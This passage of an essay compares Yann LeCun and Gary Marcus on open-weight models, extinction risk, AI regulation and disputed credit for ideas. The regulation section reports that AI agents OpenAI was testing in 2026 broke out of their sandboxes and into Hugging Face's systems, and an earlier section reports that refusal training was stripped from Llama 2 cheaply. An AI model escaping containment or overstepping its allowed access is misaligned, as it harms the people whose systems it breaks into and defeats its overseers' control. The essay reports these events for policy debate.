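LeCun's line between research and products is much less clear for Galactica and open models than for a laboratory experiment or a medical device. Meta called Galactica a research demo but offered it to everyone, and anyone can download an open model's parameters and build them into a product.

### Llama

Meta released its language model Llama to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted its weights, the model's trained parameters, where anyone could copy them. That July, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 openly and allowed most businesses to use them. Such open-weight models became LeCun's main political cause. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he thinks a handful of companies will have enormous influence over what everyone reads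 and believes if they own all the assistants. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would give a few companies that control.

Marcus fears concentrated power too, and in September 2026 he called it "highly dangerous" in itself. But he would deal with it by regulating the companies, and he objects that nobody can recall weights after releasing them. Meta could close the Galactica demo in a morning but could not retrieve copies of the model, which, as The Conversation noted at the time, remained available to anyone. A company can block a user of a closed model, correct a fault or withdraw the whole system, but it can do none of this for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

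Safety training does not solve the problem either. In 2023 Palisade Research took a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and, for less than $200, trained it to stop refusing most of them. A year later Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's licence forbade. The report shows that Meta could not enforce its licence, but the model was small and old, and was probably of little use to the Chinese army. Galactica's weights have also circulated since 2022 without any known disaster. So far the experience with open weights supports LeCun's position. It can't settle the matter, because the objection is that a more capable model could prove dangerous and the company would be unable to undo its release.

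In the comments below Gelman's post, LeCun wrote that he was scared of machine guns "in the wrong hands" but did not mind them in the hands of a democracy's well-trained army. By that reasoning, a model as dangerous as a machine gun should not be available for anyone to download. LeCun's case for openness therefore depends on current models being far less dangerous than that, which he believes they are.

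Meta has moved away from LeCun's position on open models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, a few months after LeCun left, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights, and said it hoped to open-source later versions.

### Extinction

The two men are closer on extinction than their record on regulation suggests. LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*) and has not softened his view. He said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would wipe out humanity. In an interview for Fortune published on 1 October, he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario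 Amodei, "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who work on AI risk, "super toxic".

Marcus also rejects the prediction, but is politer about the people who make it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that they were sincere but thought them poor judges of how the world works outside their own field. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, but wrote that he had never seen a convincing account of how a hostile one would manage to kill every last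 person.

This argument is more durable than LeCun's. LeCun told reporters in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces what people already know. He added that progress is gradual in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His first reason weakens as models improve, and software is an awkward exception because an AI system needs software skill to break into computers.

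Marcus and LeCun disagree about what the warnings achieve. LeCun told Forlini that the warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus thinks they have been excellent marketing, since investors put in billions more each time, and have made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Both could be right if the warnings frighten the public and attract investors. Marcus lists the pause letter among the publicity successes of the "Doomers" without mentioning that he signed it.

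### Regulation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Similar attacks targeted government websites in Australia and the United States, and *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

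He may be right about the sandboxes. But if the incidents were "totally preventable", as he also said, some of the world's richest companies failed to prevent them, and that is a reason to make them take precautions. The incidents also weaken his distinction between products and research. As MacCarthy and Beier stress, the models involved had not reached the public, so rules that applied only to released products would have come too late.

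Marcus wants more AI regulation than LeCun does, but he does not support every proposal. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a bill to halt AI development in the United States and outlaw systems that match human abilities. He argued that a permanent ban in one country would leave that country behind, and that the bill neglected present harms. He would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and liked a proposal to let companies build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority that they can control them. On 29 September, when technology executives met President Trump, Marcus told a television interviewer that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

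Both men compare AI to aviation. LeCun said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Marcus says that commercial flying is safe because governments regulate it at many levels and courts hold companies liable. The comparison supports Marcus's argument better, because aviation authorities rather than manufacturers set the standards. Those authorities also require permission for test flights, which is relevant because the agents of 2026 escaped during testing.

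## Did LeCun take up Marcus's criticisms without credit?

By 2022 LeCun was telling interviewers that language models would not reach human-level intelligence on their own, and Marcus thought he recognised his own arguments. Marcus's complaint since then has conflated three questions: who made the arguments first, whether LeCun got them from Marcus, and whether LeCun had a duty to cite him. That duty doesn't depend on influence, because a scholar who knows of earlier work should mention it even if he reached the same conclusion by himself.

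### From etiquette to plagiarism

Marcus made the charge in September 2022, the day after ZDNET published its interview with LeCun. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus called LeCun's failure to share credit "an absolute violation of academic etiquette". He did not allege plagiarism, because he thought LeCun had "probably reached these conclusions honestly" after seeing current systems fail.

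Two years later LeCun asked Marcus on LinkedIn "what idea" he had in mind, and Marcus replied with an open letter. It listed his criticisms of language models (they need too much data, reason unreliably, make things up and lack a world model) and proposals such as more work on common sense and physical reasoning. Marcus wrote that LeCun kept dismissing his ideas and later arriving at them without citing him, and that the two should be allies.

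In November 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* ran an admiring profile of LeCun, Marcus accused him of "the plagiarism of ideas". Marcus listed five things he said LeCun was publicly known for: convolutional networks, doubts about LLMs, doubts about scaling, common sense and world models. He wrote that LeCun "originated exactly none of these ideas" and rarely credited the people who did.

He took the phrase from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. He accurately quoted its definition, which covers appropriating someone else's idea, even a metaphor, without crediting the originator. But the office's *Plagiarism of ideas* is a page of advice on ethical writing, and it later refers to ideas "borrowed from others". The binding definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plagiarism* (2024), expressly excludes "authorship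 or credit disputes". It is part of the US health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which does not apply to LeCun's work at Meta.

The advice includes an example of borrowing. In 1979 Alan Gilchrist, who studied how people see shades of grey, thanked John Robinson in *Scientific American* for helping him with a problem. Robinson was a plumber who had made a useful suggestion in conversation, and Gilchrist owed him credit because the idea was his. The Office of Research Integrity adds that people sometimes forget where they met an idea and later take it for their own. That could have happened to LeCun after years of arguing with Marcus, but nobody can show that it did. For a charge of plagiarism to hold, Marcus must have influenced LeCun as well as had the ideas first. In 2022 Marcus himself thought LeCun had probably reached them independently.

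### The paired quotations

Marcus's main evidence in 2022 was a list that paired LeCun's remarks to ZDNET with older remarks by Marcus. Five of the pairs are below. In the third, "reinforcement learning" means learning by trial and error from rewards.

| LeCun in ZDNET, September 2022 | Marcus | Where Marcus said it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence" | Deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI | *Critical Appraisal*, January 2018 | Similar claim, but LeCun's half is a headline |
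| Current approaches are "necessary but not sufficient" | Deep learning is "simply one tool among many" | *Critical Appraisal*, January 2018 | Same claim about existing systems |
| Reinforcement learning will "never be enough" | It is "misleading" to credit it with forming concepts | *Critical Appraisal*, January 2018 | Different claims |
| "AI systems need to be able to reason" | Deep learning has "little to offer" on commonsense reasoning | *Critical Appraisal*, January 2018 | Common view |
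| "There's no way this ladder is going to get us there" | "A better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon" | *The New Yorker*, November 2012 | Common saying |

Marcus admitted that the first LeCun "quotation" was a headline. He also trimmed it, which made the claim stronger. The full headline, on ZDNET's interview, begins "Most of today's AI approaches".

The remark about reinforcement learning is the interviewer's paraphrase. LeCun's reason for it was that people and animals learn mostly by watching, whereas Marcus's point was that a program can play Breakout well without having the concept of a wall. LeCun also told ZDNET that he had been calling supervised and reinforcement learning insufficient for seven or eight years, including in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If he remembered correctly, he started well before Marcus's 2018 paper.

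The pairing on reasoning leaves out a disagreement. Almost everyone in AI wants machines that reason, but LeCun wanted to get there "without explicit symbol manipulation", whereas Marcus thought deep learning had little to contribute. The definition Marcus later cited does cover metaphors, but he could hardly claim the ladder metaphor as his own, since he had introduced it in 2012 as a paraphrase of "an old parable".

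In his November 2018 tweet, almost eleven months after the *Critical Appraisal*, LeCun did express a view close to Marcus's that deep learning is "necessary but not sufficient". Marcus had held that view since at least 2012, when he described deep learning as "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines" (excerpted in pbokelly, 2012, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*).

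In his open letter, Marcus tries to show that LeCun had earlier believed the opposite. He quotes LeCun's 2015 review with Hinton and Bengio, which credits big networks with the fast, intuitive inference behind common sense, and concludes that LeCun then thought big networks were all one needed. The review doesn't support that reading, since it ends with a prediction that major progress will come from systems that combine learned representations with "complex reasoning". Marcus is right that the review contains very little about common sense. But he also notes that concern about common sense in AI goes back to John McCarthy in the late 1950s, so neither man can claim credit for it.

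### Who doubted language models first

Marcus wrote in 2025 that he was "likely the first" to argue that LLMs would not lead to AGI. He dates this to the autumn of 2019, when he posted tests of GPT-2 on Twitter and argued that the model had no robust representation of how events unfold over time. Marcus quotes LeCun as replying that Marcus was wrong and "fighting a rear-guard battle".

Although the tweet is good evidence that LeCun was hostile to Marcus, it does little to show that he thought language models were enough, because he already had doubts about them. On Lex Fridman's podcast at the end of August 2019, he said that BERT, Google's language model, had "a shallow understanding of text" and that human-level intelligence would need language grounded in reality. Fridman asked whether the ability to keep building on knowledge could emerge as networks grew. LeCun said this was not clear,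 and that there was "a need for new ideas". He added that he had been advocating predictive models of the world "for like five years now".

Others also wrote about GPT-2 in 2019, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thought it vastly better than an earlier chatbot but called a headline about it being too dangerous to release "overwrought". Marcus's best claim to priority may be older than the one he makes. In 2015, he and Davis reviewed programs that relied on word patterns and judged them "unlikely to suffice" for commonsense reasoning.

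Marcus argued at length against language models in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He called GPT-2 a triumph for learning from data and also a sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes the passage and points out that GPT-3, with about a hundred times as many parameters, did significantly better on questions GPT-2 had failed. Marcus wrote in *The Next Decade in AI*, in February 2020, that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger bodies of text was "like waiting for a miracle".

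LeCun's Facebook post on GPT-3 followed on 27 October 2020. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quotes him as writing that building intelligent machines by scaling up language models "is like building high-altitude airplanes to ...". This might break altitude records, he wrote, but reaching the moon would take "a completely different approach". Robitzki's *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3* reports that he also wrote that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of such models. According to Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, he said that GPT-3 had no knowledge of "how the world actually works" beyond what was present in the statistics of text.

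LeCun's post cited tests by Nabla, a medical-technology firm that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded. In those tests, GPT-3 failed to add up a medical bill and told a mock patient to kill himself. LeCun may have enjoyed criticising a rival company's product, but the tests gave him a new reason for his doubts that did not come from Marcus.

On the narrow claim that larger language models would not produce intelligence, Marcus's developed argument came about eight months before LeCun's. Strangely, Marcus understated his lead in 2025, when he wrote that he was "probably the first person" to doubt scaling publicly, "back in 2022". If that date were right, LeCun would have been earlier by more than a year.

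On 23 August 2022, three months before Galactica, Browning and LeCun went further in *AI and the limits of language*, writing that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". They argued that a sentence carries little of what people need to understand it. "The box was in the pen" could be about a playpen or an ink pen, and people know which because they know the sizes of things. Language compresses a shared understanding that people acquire by looking, handling and imitating, and it leaves most of that understanding out. A model that learns only from text therefore gets a little knowledge about everything, which they compared to a mirror that seems deep but is a centimetre thick.

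Some of the essay's supporting examples no longer hold, including the remark that such models could remember only about a paragraph. But the essay clearly shows what LeCun thought before ChatGPT.

Marcus called Browning and LeCun's conclusion almost exactly his own. The conclusions are close, but their argument would be a problem for his position if he accepted it. Browning and LeCun count symbolic logic and programming languages among the forms of language that leave out most knowledge, and they criticise early symbolic AI for treating knowledge as a store of true sentences. Marcus had wanted to give machines more explicit knowledge of roughly that kind.

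Marcus's later account, that LeCun "only fully changed his mind" after Galactica failed and ChatGPT succeeded, does not fit these dates or Marcus's own post of September 2022, in which he quotes the "heat death" line and says LeCun had "finally recognized" what Marcus foresaw. Marcus supports the later date by noting that LeCun was still calling Meta's language models "amazing work" in November 2022. But LeCun could admire the models as tools without expecting them to become minds, and he had allowed in 2020 that GPT-3 might be mildly useful for creative work. His tone did change after ChatGPT. By April 2024 he was also calling language models, which he had described as an off-ramp, "a distraction, a dead end", as The Next Web (2024) reported.

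### Ideas and working systems

LeCun thought it ridiculous to give all the credit to whoever had an idea first, because he saw having the idea as the easy part. He described to ZDNET "a whole chain" that runs from the idea to making it work on a toy problem, then on a real one, then explaining why it works, and finally deploying it. He said that a couple of the ideas in his own 2022 paper might be new, but that he claimed no priority on most of it.

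Marcus points out, for example, that Kunihiko Fukushima did the foundational work on convolutional networks in 1979 and 1980, and that Wei Zhang and colleagues trained such a network by backpropagation in 1988, a year before LeCun published his. Zhang's paper was in Japanese with an English abstract, and Marcus calls it little known, so LeCun may well have worked independently. LeCun's group then developed the technology into a system that was reading cheques in cash machines by 1994. Fukushima and Zhang came first, but LeCun deserves much of the credit for showing that the method was useful.

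The chain suits inventions much better than criticisms. Nobody can deploy the claim that language models reason badly, and the nearest equivalent is to test it, which Marcus did. LeCun's own world-model design also hadn't got far along the chain in 2022, when he told ZDNET that he might meet obstacles he couldn't overcome.

In the same interview, LeCun said that Marcus had "never contributed anything" to AI and, wrongly, that he had no peer-reviewed papers in the field. ZDNET added Marcus's list of papers as a correction. One, from 1998, reported his experiments with neural networks. He had written several AI papers with Davis, who works in LeCun's department at NYU. ZDNET then interviewed Marcus too. In *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022), the interviewer apologises for not having checked the claim, and Marcus says that LeCun never apologised publicly.

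The mistake reflects badly on LeCun, but it also makes the charge of plagiarism harder to support. Marcus concluded from it that LeCun had not read his work, and he told ZDNET that LeCun sometimes criticised his papers from their titles alone. People can pick up an opponent's ideas without reading his papers, especially on Twitter, but this is very different from the borrowing that the Office of Research Integrity describes.

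Marcus has a stronger case about citation. LeCun knew of the *Critical Appraisal*, because he had called it mostly wrong. When he began telling interviewers that existing deep learning was necessary but insufficient, he should have acknowledged that Marcus had argued this in 2018 and explained why he still rejected Marcus's proposed remedy. *AI and the limits of language* says that "critics are right" to accuse language models of mimicry, but it doesn't name any. Magazine essays rarely carry full references, but this one could easily have named Marcus there.

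### Who invented world models

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network pioneer who co-invented the widely used LSTM network, has a separate complaint that is more specific than Marcus's. In *The Eighty-Year Argument*, DeSegur sets out the claims from a note Schmidhuber published in March 2026. Schmidhuber says his technical report of February 1990 was the first to use the term "world model" for a network that makes predictions. He also says JEPA is "essentially identical" to a system he and Daniel Prelinger described in 1992. In that system, one network forms an informative representation of its input that is also predictable from another network's representation of a different input. That sounds very like JEPA, although Schmidhuber and Prelinger tried it only with tiny networks on a problem in stereo vision.

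The argument resumed after LeCun lectured at Brown University on 1 April 2026. He told the audience that "AI sucks" and that language models fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). When he was accused of leaving out Schmidhuber, he answered on LinkedIn, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." He credited control theorists of the 1950s and 1960s and a 1990 paper by Nguyen and Widrow on learning to control a system through a neural model of it, and added that "ideas are a dime a dozen."

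He was right about world models in general. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and try out actions on it, and LeCun's 2022 paper cites him. But the claim about the 1992 system is a separate one, because it concerns a particular way of training two networks. DeSegur found that none of the main JEPA papers cites the 1992 system. Whether or not LeCun knew of it when he designed JEPA, he knows of the comparison now, and later papers ought to cite the system and explain any differences.

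Marcus accepts most of this history. He traces world models to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, and in a 2022 post he wrote that Schmidhuber deserved more credit than he himself did. Yet in the same post he said that he had seen the need for world models, which he calls cognitive models, first and that LeCun "now claims it as his own". He also thinks LeCun misunderstands what a world model is.

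He can say both things only if "world model" means something different each time. LeCun shares the general idea of planning with an internal model, but that idea is far older than either of them. Marcus's own version requires explicit, structured knowledge, and LeCun has not adopted it. Marcus can fairly claim a narrower point from 2019 and 2020, that language models in particular lacked such models and would not acquire them by being made larger.

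In his open letter, Marcus similarly argues that JEPA's separate modules show LeCun had come to accept innate structure after denying the need for it in 2017. But LeCun had already called such structure a necessary evil in February 2018. And in October 2022, months after LeCun published the JEPA design, Marcus was still telling ZDNET that LeCun would like everything to be learned.

In January 2026 Marcus announced in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that LeCun's "180 is now complete". LeCun had joined what Marcus said "sounds like" a neurosymbolic company, and its mission reminded Marcus of his own 2020 blueprint. Joining a company that uses symbols would show that LeCun thinks the approach worth trying, but not that he had given up on learning world models with neural networks, which was still his main project at AMI Labs. Marcus predicted that same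 month that the project would probably fail, so he evidently didn't think LeCun had given it up.
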